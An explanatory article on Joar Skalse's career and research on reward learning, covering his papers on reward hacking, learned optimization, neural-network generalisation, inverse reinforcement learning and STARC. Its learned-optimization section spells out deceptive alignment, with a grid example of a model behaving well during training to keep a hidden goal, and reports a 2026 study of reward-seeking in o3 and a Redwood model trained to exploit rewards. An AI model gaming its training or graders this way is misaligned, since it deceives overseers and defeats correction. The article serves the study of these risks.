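# Joar Skalse: career and research on reward learning and AI safety

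## Education, posts and collaborators

Joar Skalse is a computer scientist who works on the theory of AI safety, especially on what can go wrong when an AI system's goal comes from data. He is a postdoctoral research associate in technical AI safety in the Department of Informatics at King's College London, according to his staff page there. He received his doctorate from Oxford in 2025. Most of his papers are mathematical. They state a definition and prove what follows from it.

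Other researchers use some of those definitions as starting points. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which a system does well on an imperfect stand-in for a goal and badly on the goal itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls that definition "canonical", though particularly strict, and uses it in a proof. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites the 2022 paper when it explains the term. Skalse highlights five papers in the forum profile *Joar Skalse*, but the one on reward hacking is not among them.

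### Career

Skalse's earliest papers date from 2019. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) appeared in June and is about the possibility that a trained system ends up pursuing a goal of its own. Skalse was one of five authors, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, supported the research.

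Three months later, *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) addressed a more basic question: why neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting large sets of numbers, do well on examples outside their training data. The author note lists Skalse, Chris Mingard and Vladimir Mikulik at Hertford College, Oxford. Mikulik had also co-written the June paper, so the two papers shared two authors, although their topics look quite different. By June 2020, when Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) followed with *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Skalse was listed at Oxford's Department of Computer Science.

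A short paper from January 2021 gives a different address, at Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) argues that no theory of rational choice can do at least as well as every rival in every fair problem. In the counterexample, XDT stands for any such theory, and a person may take one of two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds $2,000 if XDT forbids taking it and nothing if XDT permits taking it. If XDT forbids the opaque box, its followers get $1,000, while someone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If XDT permits the opaque box, anyone who acts on that permission gets nothing, while someone following a rival theory that always picks the transparent box gets $1,000.

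Skalse does not treat this argument as conclusive. One reply is that followers of different theories, if they know which theory they follow, have different information about what the opaque box contains and so do not face the same problem. This reply would answer the argument, but it would also rule out some comparisons in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a box's contents depend on a prediction of the chooser's decision. The paper's acknowledgements include Caspar Oesterheld, who co-wrote *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* with Skalse, James Bell and Linda Linsefors the same year.

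The philosophy address probably reflects Skalse's tie to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which was part of that faculty. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, including AI. Oxford's record of Skalse's thesis, *Partial identifiability and misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, lists the institute's DPhil Scholars Programme as a funder (a DPhil is Oxford's PhD). The university's announcement, *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme*, advertised up to eight awards for doctoral students starting in 2019–20. Each included full funding, office space at the institute and a chance to join its Research Scholars Programme. Applicants first had to win a place in an ordinary Oxford department.

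Skalse did his doctorate in Computer Science at Oxford, where his college was St Edmund Hall and his supervisor was Alessandro Abate. Abate leads the Oxford Control and Verification group, which studies how to control complex systems and how to prove mathematically that they behave as they should. AIhub's short biography *Joar Skalse* describes his main doctoral work as reward learning, the attempt to infer a goal from data. His thesis concerns one branch of it, inferring preferences from behaviour.

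OXCAV, as the group calls itself, reports two prizes from those years. In December 2022, *All's Well That Ends Well*, by Charlie Griffin, Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Abate, won a best paper award at a workshop on machine learning safety. The paper looks for ways to prevent a system from causing side effects while still letting it finish its task. A few weeks later, a paper by Skalse and Abate won an Outstanding Paper Award at AAAI-23, a leading AI conference.

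The Future of Humanity Institute closed before Skalse finished his doctorate. According to the institute's closing statement, the Faculty of Philosophy froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff contracts, and closed it on 16 April 2024. Skalse left Oxford about a year later, on 5 May 2025, according to the University of Oxford's student page *Joar Skalse*. Earlier that year, on 28 February, he published eight posts that explain his reward learning research to a wider audience and suggest how others could contribute.

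Skalse co-founded the startup Deducto Limited and was its chief executive in 2025–26. The entry *Deducto Limited* on CorpSignals, a company-data site, lists the company under software development and gives its registration date as 30 May 2025, less than four weeks after Skalse left Oxford.

Skalse then took a post at King's College London, which lists reward learning, learning theory and "logic and symbolic AI" among his interests. He had already worked on symbolic AI in 2021, when he co-wrote a paper with Gavin Leech and Nandi Schoots on the safety properties of inductive logic programming, a method that learns explicit logical rules from examples.

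### Papers and co-authors

Evan Hubinger is first author of the 2019 paper on learned optimization, and Chris Mingard is first author of both papers on why neural networks generalise. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, worked with Skalse on the definition of reward hacking and later on *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. Adam Gleave, of the AI safety organisation FAR AI, co-wrote two papers with Skalse, one on how far data can determine a goal and one, known as *STARC*, on how to measure the difference between two goals.

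Abate is Skalse's most frequent co-author by a wide margin. ML Anthology's page for Abate lists eight main-conference papers they wrote together from 2022 to 2025, plus workshop papers. Both also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a seventeen-author proposal from 2024 for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees.

The list below draws on ML Anthology and dblp's bibliography *Joar Skalse*. The names in capitals are conferences, except *JMLR*, which is the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

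| Year | Paper | Co-authors | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *Risks from Learned Optimization* | Hubinger, van Merwijk, Mikulik, Garrabrant | Preprint |
| 2019 | *Neural networks are a priori biased* | Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Martínez-Rubio, Mikulik, Louis | Preprint |
| 2021 | *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* | Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Louis | *JMLR* |
| 2021 | *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* | Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld | NeurIPS |
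| 2022 | *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* | Howe, Krasheninnikov, Krueger | NeurIPS (with "Gaming" for "Hacking" in the title) |
| 2023 | *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Abate | AAAI |
| 2023 | *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* | Farrugia-Roberts, Russell, Abate, Gleave | ICML |
| 2023 | *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* | Abate | UAI |
| 2024 | *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* | Karwowski, Hayman, Bai, Kiendlhofer, Griffin | ICLR |
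| 2024 | *STARC* | Farnik, Motwani, Jenner, Gleave, Abate | ICLR |
| 2024 | *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* | Abate | ICLR |
| 2024 | *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* | Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell, Tegmark, Abate and 11 others | Preprint |
| 2025 | *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* | Abate | AAAI |
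| 2025 | *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* | Fluri, Lang, Abate, Forré, Krueger | ICML |

### Rewards, policies and two kinds of alignment

Nearly all of these papers use the same few concepts, which can be explained with the example of a heating controller. Once an hour, the controller reads a thermometer in the hall and then sets the boiler and the radiator valves.

A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to each step the controller takes. It might give 1 point for each hour the hall stays between 19 and 21 degrees, and subtract 0.2 points if the boiler ran. It specifies the goal but not how to reach it. A *policy* is a rule for how to act in each situation, such as "boiler on below 19.5 degrees, otherwise off". *Reinforcement learning* (RL) means finding a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. The term also covers the methods for doing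 this.

"Over time" needs a precise meaning. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use the standard one. Write *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) for the reward when the agent takes action *a* in situation *s* and finds itself in situation *s*′. The *return* of a whole run is then

*G* = *R*(*s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁) + γ*R*(*s*₁, *a*₁, *s*₂) + γ²*R*(*s*₂, *a*₂, *s*₃) + …

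Here γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a point in ten hours is worth about 0.35 of a point now. The value of a policy π, written *J*(π), is its average return, and an optimal policy has the highest possible *J*.

A policy that keeps the hall warm by running the boiler every hour earns 0.8 an hour, so its value is 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8. A policy that keeps the hall just as warm but runs the boiler only every second hour, starting with the first, has a value of about 8.9, so it is better by this reward function. A policy that never heats a cold house scores 0. A reward function ranks every possible policy in this way, and much of Skalse's work is about when two different reward functions produce the same ranking, or nearly the same.

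The rule about the hall was easy to write, but it leaves out most of what a household cares about, such as damp, noise or a baby's bedroom. *Reward learning* tries to avoid this problem by inferring the reward function from data. The householder could compare records of two days and say which was better. Or the system could watch how the householder sets the dial and infer their preferences from that, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL).

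Skalse and colleagues point out that several reward functions can fit the data equally well, however much data there is. Someone who keeps the thermostat low may like cool rooms or may dislike large bills. A longer record of the same low setting would not reveal which, but the difference matters a good deal if energy becomes cheap.

Hubinger and colleagues named two ways a trained system can fail to do what people want. One is a failure of *outer alignment*, the problem of specifying the right goal. The controller's reward function fails in this way because the only thermometer is in the hall, so a policy that heats the hall and shuts off the bedrooms can get the maximum reward while the family upstairs is cold.

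*Inner alignment* is the problem of making a trained system pursue the goal it was trained on. Suppose the designers repair the reward function to give points for warmth wherever people are and take points off for heating an empty house. They train the controller over one winter, when the lights are on exactly when somebody is home. A controller that has learned to aim for "warm when the lights are on" will score as well that winter as one that aims for "warm when somebody is home". But if the family goes on holiday and leaves a lamp on a timer, the first controller will heat an empty house, even though there was nothing wrong with the reward function.

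Hubinger and colleagues apply the second term only to a learned system that searches through actions or plans for ones that score well on some internal objective. The term doesn't apply to a plain thermostat, which has no such objective. They also leave open whether developers could avoid the inner problem by preventing training from producing such systems. If developers can't do that reliably, they will have to solve both problems.

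## Learned optimization and why neural networks generalise

The inner alignment problem arises only if training produces a system that runs a search of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization* is mostly about when that might happen and what goal the system would have.

### How training could produce a second optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimizer* if it searches through options and scores them against an internal objective. A system can behave usefully without being an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the cap's designer did the searching. Likewise, a network can classify images very accurately without running a search.

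The training algorithm does search, adjusting the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to score better on an objective that the programmers chose. Hubinger and colleagues call this algorithm the *base optimizer* and its goal the *base objective*. If the trained network also runs a search, they call it a *mesa-optimizer*, after a Greek word for "below", and its goal the *mesa-objective*. The mesa-objective is whatever goal happened to give good results in training, and nobody chooses it directly.

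One reason to expect such networks is variety. Training can tune a network's reactions in advance, or it can build a network that works out what to do when a situation comes up. Hubinger and colleagues compare the two in a toy model that measures search effort in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Training has *P* bits to spend on *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. Building a network that can do *x* bits of search for itself costs *f*(*x*) bits, and the rest goes into tuning, spread over all *N* situations. Each situation then gets

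(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

Suppose *P* is 1,000 bits and each bit of search takes 20 bits to build. Using all of *P* to build search gives 50 bits in every situation, however many there are. Using it all for tuning gives each situation 100 bits if there are ten, but only one bit if there are 1,000. The model assumes that tuning for one situation never helps with another. This is rarely true, so the model probably overstates the benefit of search.

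Another reason is compression. A general procedure for solving mazes takes up less space than a list of every turn in a long maze, so if training favours short descriptions, it might find the general procedure even when it uses only one maze.

Other pressures make a trained system less likely to use search. Training usually proceeds by small improvements, so it may never reach an algorithm that is useless until most of it is in place. Limiting running time also favours ready-made heuristics over search. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that existing systems did not contain dangerous mesa-optimizers, but noted that there was no general, precise definition to check this against.

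### Why the goal could be wrong

Different goals can earn the same score in training, as with the heating controller and the lights. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. If it has instead learned to reach red things, it will navigate skilfully to the wrong place when the doors are blue and other objects are red. The paper calls this *pseudo-alignment*, meaning that the agent's goal matches the base objective only on the training data.

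The wrong goal may even be easier to learn. A cleaning robot that aims to fill its dust container will clean floors well until it finds a potted plant and fills the container with soil. But the robot can easily measure the dust in its container, and doesn't have to work out how its actions relate to what its owners want. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about evolution. People avoid stubbing their toes because it hurts. A child who cared only about passing on genes would have to work out that a sore toe slightly lowers the chance of having children twenty years later.

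More varied training would expose the agent that likes red things, but it might not expose a model that can tell when it is in training. Hubinger and colleagues call this case *deceptive alignment*. In their example, a model moves around a three-by-three grid for five rounds. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the model's own objective is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. The training algorithm can change the model only after each of the first two rounds. If the model goes to B in either of them, the algorithm makes it aim for A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A both times, it keeps its objective and can reach B in the remaining three rounds. By its own objective, the model should therefore go to A until training ends.

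For deceptive alignment to arise, the model's objective must extend beyond the next change to its parameters, the model must have some understanding of what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end eventually. The grid example assumes all three. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear when training would encourage such a long-range objective. This is probably the weakest part of the argument.

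### Two senses of "optimizer"

Two months after the paper, Skalse's *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019) distinguished two meanings of the word. In the first sense, an optimizer runs an optimization algorithm, like a program that works out the most profitable production plan for a factory. In the second, it reliably pushes its surroundings towards some state, as people do. The factory program can be excellent at its calculations without acting on anything, while a simple RL agent that looks up its actions in a table can steer its environment without running an internal search.

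Skalse thought that some safety arguments shifted from one sense to the other. His example was a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which a program that searches for solutions finds a plan to acquire more computers and remove people who might interrupt it. Skalse accepted that such a program might be very powerful at searching, but saw no explanation of why it would start acting on the world.

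One commenter suggested that a network may begin as a searcher and later become an agent, because training can change a system from outside. The same commenter thought that a searcher was enough for pseudo-alignment, but that deception probably required an agent. Another objected that every program affects its surroundings because it runs on a physical machine. That is true, but slightly warming a room is different from steering events towards a goal. Skalse did not rule out that a searcher could become an agent, but he wanted people to argue for that step. The first commenter's point about training supports it only for systems that are still learning.

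### Evidence from 2026

The 2019 paper contained theory but no experiments. In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, which tested a related worry on OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They call a model *reward-seeking* if it has some representation of its grader, the process that scores its work, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

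Such a model is hard to spot because it behaves like a well-behaved one whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. Telling it in a prompt that the grader has changed may not expose it, since models may not always treat claims in a prompt as true. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it further on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers.

They made two copies of each model. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while users or OpenAI's leadership prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, they reversed the preferences. The *grader gap* is the difference in how often the two copies use list comprehensions. If the first copy uses them 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the graders' favour.

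The team applied this to successive versions of o3 from a capabilities-focused RL run with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late versions. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the gap stayed small. In one honesty test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without the tool. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise far more in the late version than in the early one.

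They checked the measure on models with known habits. The open model gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 33 points on comprehensions. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained a version of it to exploit its rewards, and that version had a gap of 86 points. The gap changed far less in a second such model, based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's view that this model had learned the habit more weakly.

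This is good evidence that RL can make a model's behaviour depend on its beliefs about grading, which is close to the second condition for deceptive alignment. It is much weaker evidence for the other two conditions. The measure does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another goal, and it does not test for internal search. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a classic reward-seeker as a model that wants high reward on the current episode. Such a model would have no long-range objective to protect, but it could still behave badly whenever it thought nobody was grading it.

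### Which solution does training find?

The red doors are an example of a more general puzzle. A large neural network can fit its training data in an enormous number of ways, most of which would give poor answers on new data. Networks can even memorise random labels for images, yet when the labels are correct they usually learn something that also works on new images.

One possible explanation is that the usual training method, *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), steers towards good solutions. SGD starts from random parameters and repeatedly changes them to reduce the error on small batches of data. Another possible explanation is that good solutions are so common among the possible parameter settings that almost any method would find them. Mingard and colleagues compared two probabilities to test these explanations in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*

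Let *S* be the training data and *f* a function, here a particular set of answers on the training and test examples. *P*<sub>SGD</sub>(*f* | *S*) is the probability that SGD ends at *f* once it makes no errors on *S*. *P*<sub>B</sub>(*f* | *S*) is the probability of getting *f* by picking parameters at random and keeping only picks that fit *S*. For any function that fits the data,

*P*<sub>B</sub>(*f* | *S*) = *P*(*f*) / *P*(*S*)

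where *P*(*f*) is the chance that random parameters give *f*, and *P*(*S*) is the chance that they fit the data at all. The letter B stands for Bayesian, since this is how Bayes' rule updates a prior probability on evidence.

The researchers estimated the first probability by training between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment and counting how often each function appeared. Random parameters almost never fit thousands of examples, so they could not estimate the second probability by counting. They used Gaussian processes instead, which are statistical models that very wide random networks closely resemble.

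| Data | Question | Training / test examples | Type of network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Is a handwritten digit odd or even? | 10,000 / 100 | Fully connected |
| Fashion-MNIST | Which of two groups does a garment belong to? | 10,000 / 100 | Fully connected and convolutional |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 45,000 / 50 | LSTM, which reads text in sequence |
| Ionosphere | Does a signal show structure in the ionosphere? | 301 / 50 | Fully connected |

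With 100 test images and two possible answers for each, about 10³⁰ functions fit the MNIST training data. In the main experiment, which took a million samples from each method, 913 functions appeared in both sets. These accounted for 97.70% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under random sampling. A function's two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten, and a few dozen functions accounted for 90% of the total probability. Average test errors were also close, at 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

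Most of the bias towards good solutions seems to exist before training starts. It comes from the *parameter-function map*, which maps each setting of the parameters to the function it produces. Simple functions take up far more of the parameter space than complicated ones, and they tend to do well on these tasks.

The training method, batch size and learning rate do have smaller effects. The agreement was looser in experiments that needed a further approximation to estimate the Bayesian probability. The networks were also small and answered yes-or-no questions, so the result may not carry over to large language models. A preference for simplicity doesn't solve the problem of the red doors either, since "something red" may well be simpler than "a door".

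### The dispute over singular learning theory

Singular learning theory offers another account of generalisation. The AXRP podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) introduces it as a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to include deep neural networks. Its central quantity is the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), which roughly measures how many parameters matter near a given setting. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe proved that, with enough data, a Bayesian learner concentrates on settings with a low RLCT. This does not necessarily mean that such learners prefer simple functions.

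Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argued that this doesn't follow. His counterexample is a learner with 15 parameters:

*f*(*x*) = θ₁*x*⁴ + θ₂θ₃*x*³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆*x*² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀*x* + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

If this learner is trained on the single data point *f*(1) = 1, the constant function *f*(*x*) = 1 and *x*⁴ both fit. Skalse argues that *x*⁴ has the lower RLCT because more changes to the parameters leave it unchanged. The learner would therefore favour *x*⁴, although the constant function is simpler and the more natural guess. In his view, the theory guarantees good results only relative to the learner's own built-in expectations, which may not suit real problems.

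Foré replied in *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* that the RLCT already depends on the parameter-function map, so the odd result comes from the odd way Skalse set up the learner. Foré added that the theory does bear on generalisation, because with *n* data points a Bayesian learner's expected error approaches the RLCT divided by *n*.

Other defenders called the polynomial unrepresentative. If three hidden units are enough to solve a problem and the network being trained has four, there are many ways to make the spare unit irrelevant, so the simpler solution gets a lower RLCT. Skalse agreed that low RLCT and simplicity probably go together in real networks, but he objected that this is an extra assumption and that most of the explanation depends on it.

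Murfet did the most to settle the matter, by separating two questions: how models with so many parameters can generalise at all, and why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. He thought singular learning theory came close to answering the first but was far from answering the second. Skalse said this was exactly his criticism, and Murfet accepted that some popular accounts of the theory could mislead readers.

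Skalse's explanation has a gap too. Another commenter pointed out that any simple parameter-function map that favours some functions over others will tend to disfavour very complicated ones. This also applies to polynomial models, which often generalise badly. The bias that Mingard and colleagues measured is real, but it remains unclear why it is so much more useful in neural networks.

The two sides also differed on Watanabe's assumption of unlimited data. Skalse argued that classical theory already explains generalisation in that case. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* adds that the approximation can be very far off with realistic amounts of data. Defenders answered that its accuracy has to be tested by experiment, and that it had worked surprisingly well in small models. Both sides expected SLT to help explain sudden changes during training. In 2024, Hoogland and colleagues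 used it to find distinct stages in how models learn from examples in their prompts, according to Carroll, a co-author.

### Would scaling be enough?

In January 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT's release, Skalse's post *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* (2023) collected ten reasons to doubt that larger language models, with relatively minor additions, would reach human-level general intelligence. He said that the post was deliberately one-sided and that he was very uncertain.

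Skalse argued that a lookup table storing enough text could eventually predict the next word as well as anything can, but would need an impossible amount of data. Evidence that language models keep improving as they grow therefore doesn't show that they will become good enough with practical resources. Skalse also doubted that networks learn general rules. For instance, a basic network that learns to copy odd binary numbers won't reliably copy even ones.

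A commenter objected that several of the arguments would also rule out human intelligence, because people forget things and brains are networks of neurons too. Skalse answered that brains probably don't learn by gradient descent and so may end up with a different internal organisation. That is possible, but the claim about neural networks still has little direct support.

Some of his examples are out of date. He noted that GPT-3, a model from 2020, could play chess but could not solve a small maze described in words or reverse a long word. An AI agent in 2026 can do both of these tasks by writing a short program. His point about long-term memory is less clearly out of date. Agents can save notes and read them later, but Skalse was asking for models that keep adding knowledge to their parameters without losing what they had already learned.

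These successes don't show that scale alone was enough. Current systems combine large text predictors with tools, long written reasoning and a lot of RL, and Højmark and colleagues say every leading lab is scaling up RL. The view Skalse was questioning allowed for minor additions, and in the comments he counted the extra training behind ChatGPT as one. Today's RL is harder to call minor, so people who agree about what the systems can do may still disagree about whether he was wrong.

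## The Oxford thesis: inferring preferences from behaviour

Skalse's thesis, *Partial identifiability and misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, is about a step before inner alignment, in which designers try to infer the right goal from people's behaviour. Every inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) method needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how preferences produce behaviour. Human behaviour is too complicated for any such model to be exactly right, so Skalse examines whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward function or could lead to a badly wrong one. In a long article with the same title, Skalse and Abate write that the problem may be manageable in the first case but "practically insurmountable" in the second.

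The answer matters less to an engineer who wants a robot to copy an expert, since any reward function that leads to good copying will do. The thesis is mainly about finding out what a person wants.

### Three models of behaviour

Most IRL methods use one of three models, which Skalse and Abate compared in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The simplest, *optimality*, assumes that the person always picks a best action.

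*Boltzmann rationality* allows for mistakes but assumes that costly ones are rarer. Let *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) be the average return from taking action *a* in situation *s* and acting optimally from then on. The probability that the person picks *a* is proportional to

exp(β*Q*\*(*s*, *a*))

where β is the temperature parameter, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. If β is 1 and the only two actions are worth 2 and 1, the person picks the better one about 73% of the time.

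*Causal entropy maximisation* assumes that the person values some randomness for its own sake, and so maximises the average of

Σ γ<sup>*t*</sup> (*R*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>, *s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) + α*H*(π(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>)))

Here the entropy *H* measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices, and α sets how much the entropy counts. The resulting policy resembles a Boltzmann-rational one, except that the person takes their own later randomness into account.

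All three models also need a discount rate and a description of the environment's dynamics, meaning how likely each action is to lead to each new situation.

### Why several reward functions fit the same behaviour

Even a correct model usually leaves many possible reward functions. One source of ambiguity is *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Choose any function Φ that gives a number to each situation, and change the reward function to

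*R*₂(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*₁(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Over a whole run, each later value of Φ is added once and subtracted once with the same discount, so only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. Every policy faces the same starting situations, so this term does not change how policies rank.

For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent can detour through a side room. If the agent gets 9 extra points for entering the room and loses 10 for leaving it one step later, the detour's value changes by 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, so the agent has no reason to act differently.

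Another source is *S′-redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average fixed. For example, a coin toss that gives a reward of 4 or 0 has the same average as one that always gives 2. Skalse and colleagues proved that these two kinds of change, alone or combined, are the only ones that leave a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-maximising policy unchanged. An optimal policy reveals even less about the reward, because it shows which actions are best but not how much worse the others are.

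This ambiguity is harmless if every remaining reward function leads to the same decision. For example, someone who only wants a good policy for the same environment can use any of them. But if the dynamics change, an action's outcomes may average out differently. Skalse and colleagues proved that, wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, a reward function that fits all the data can give actions any average reward.

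Economists had studied a closely related problem for decades under the name *dynamic discrete choice*, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) show that, under a standard assumption about the unobserved factors that influence a choice, the economists' model gives the same kind of choice probabilities as entropy-based IRL. Both fields also face the problem that several reward functions explain the same behaviour. Skalse and colleagues added an exact account of this ambiguity for several kinds of data, including comparisons between runs, and a way to check whether it matters for a given use.

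### When the behavioural model is wrong

The misspecification paper, which won the Outstanding Paper Award at AAAI-23, treats a behavioural model as a function that turns a reward function into a policy. The IRL method assumes a model *f*, while the person actually behaves according to *g*. If the person's true reward function is *R*\*, the method takes the observed policy *g*(*R*\*) and searches for a reward function *R*<sub>*h*</sub> with *f*(*R*<sub>*h*</sub>) = *g*(*R*\*).

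Skalse and Abate call *f* robust to misspecification with *g* if four conditions hold:

- If *f*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂), then *R*₁ and *R*₂ are equivalent.
- If *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂), then *R*₁ and *R*₂ are equivalent.
- Any policy that *g* can produce, *f* can produce too.
- *f* and *g* are different.

The first condition is the main one: the method always finds a reward function equivalent to the true one. The second requires the method to succeed when its model is correct. The third excludes behaviour that is impossible under that model, so there is no need to specify what the method would do with it.

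The results depend on whether two reward functions count as equivalent when they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, only when they rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Wrong β only |
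| Causal entropy maximisation | Some, but with no simple description | Wrong α only |

The optimality model does badly because it assumes that every action is a best action, so mistakes are counted as preferences. The Boltzmann model is robust to many kinds of mistake. It would still lead to the right optimal policies for someone who usually picks the best action and otherwise picks at random. This is a good reason to prefer it when the aim is to find a best policy, but the guarantee doesn't cover the ranking of the other policies, which matters in practice because RL often stops short of the best policy.

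None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or wrong dynamics, even by the looser standard. The same is true of any model whose predictions don't change under potential shaping (for the discount rate) or S′-redistribution (for the dynamics), which probably includes most sensible models. The only exception for the discount rate is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next.

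Suppose an agent with discount factor γ is indifferent between 1 unit now and a prize in five steps. The prize must be worth 1/γ⁵ units when received, which is about 1.69 if an observer assumes γ is 0.9 and about 3.05 if the observer assumes 0.8. Both values are consistent with the agent's indifference, but they can lead to different predictions about other choices, such as one between 1.5 units now and the prize in two steps. If the true factor is 0.9, the delayed prize is worth about 1.37 and the agent takes the 1.5 units. An observer who assumed 0.8 values the delayed prize at about 1.95 and wrongly predicts that the agent will wait.

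This is a fairly large error in the discount rate. In 2023, Skalse and Abate thought that if the assumed rate and dynamics were nearly right, the learned reward function would "presumably" be similar to the true one. They could not check this, because their definition counted two reward functions as either equivalent or different and did not measure how different they were.

### Measuring the distance between reward functions

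Directly comparing the numbers in two reward functions doesn't show how similar their goals are. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the numbers a great deal but doesn't change the goal. Rewards of +0.001 and −0.001 are almost equal, yet they can express opposite goals.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, solved this by putting reward functions into a standard form before comparing them. STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, has three steps:

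1. *Canonicalise.* Replace each reward function with a representative of all those that differ from it only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution.
2. *Normalise.* Divide the result by its size, so that the scale no longer matters.
3. *Measure.* Take the distance between the two results.

One way to do the first step is to pick any fixed policy π, work out the average return *V*<sup>π</sup>(*s*) from each situation, and replace *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) with the average, over the possible next situations *S*′, of

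*R*(*s*, *a*, *S*′) − *V*<sup>π</sup>(*s*) + γ*V*<sup>π</sup>(*S*′)

In a common version, the final distance ranges from 0 to 1. Two reward functions have distance 0 if they rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A distance of about 0.5 means the two are nearly unrelated, as almost all pairs are.

The distance also limits regret, the true reward lost by following the wrong goal. Let *R*₁ be the true reward function and *R*₂ the learned one, and suppose that a system switches from policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that *R*₂ ranks at least as high. Then

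*J*₁(π₁) − *J*₁(π₂) ≤ *U* × (max *J*₁ − min *J*₁) × *d*(*R*₁, *R*₂)

where *U* is a constant and the bracket is the gap between the best and worst possible policies. The reason is geometric. A policy's value is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often and how soon the policy collects it. We can therefore picture the policies as points in a solid shape and each reward function as a direction across it. STARC distance tracks the angle between two directions. If the angle is small, a move that goes up in one direction can't go far down in the other.

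Skalse and colleagues also proved a lower bound, which means that when the distance is large, some switch of this kind must lose a lot of reward. Any other measure with both bounds differs from STARC by at most constant factors.

EPIC, which Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, also removes potential shaping and scale, but not S′-redistribution, so it can place two reward functions almost as far apart as possible even when they rank every policy identically. It gives an upper bound on regret, but only relative to the size of the numbers in the reward function, which can be huge even when the gap between the best and worst policies is tiny. EPIC's advantage over STARC is that it doesn't depend on the environment's dynamics, although STARC needs only samples of what happens after each action.

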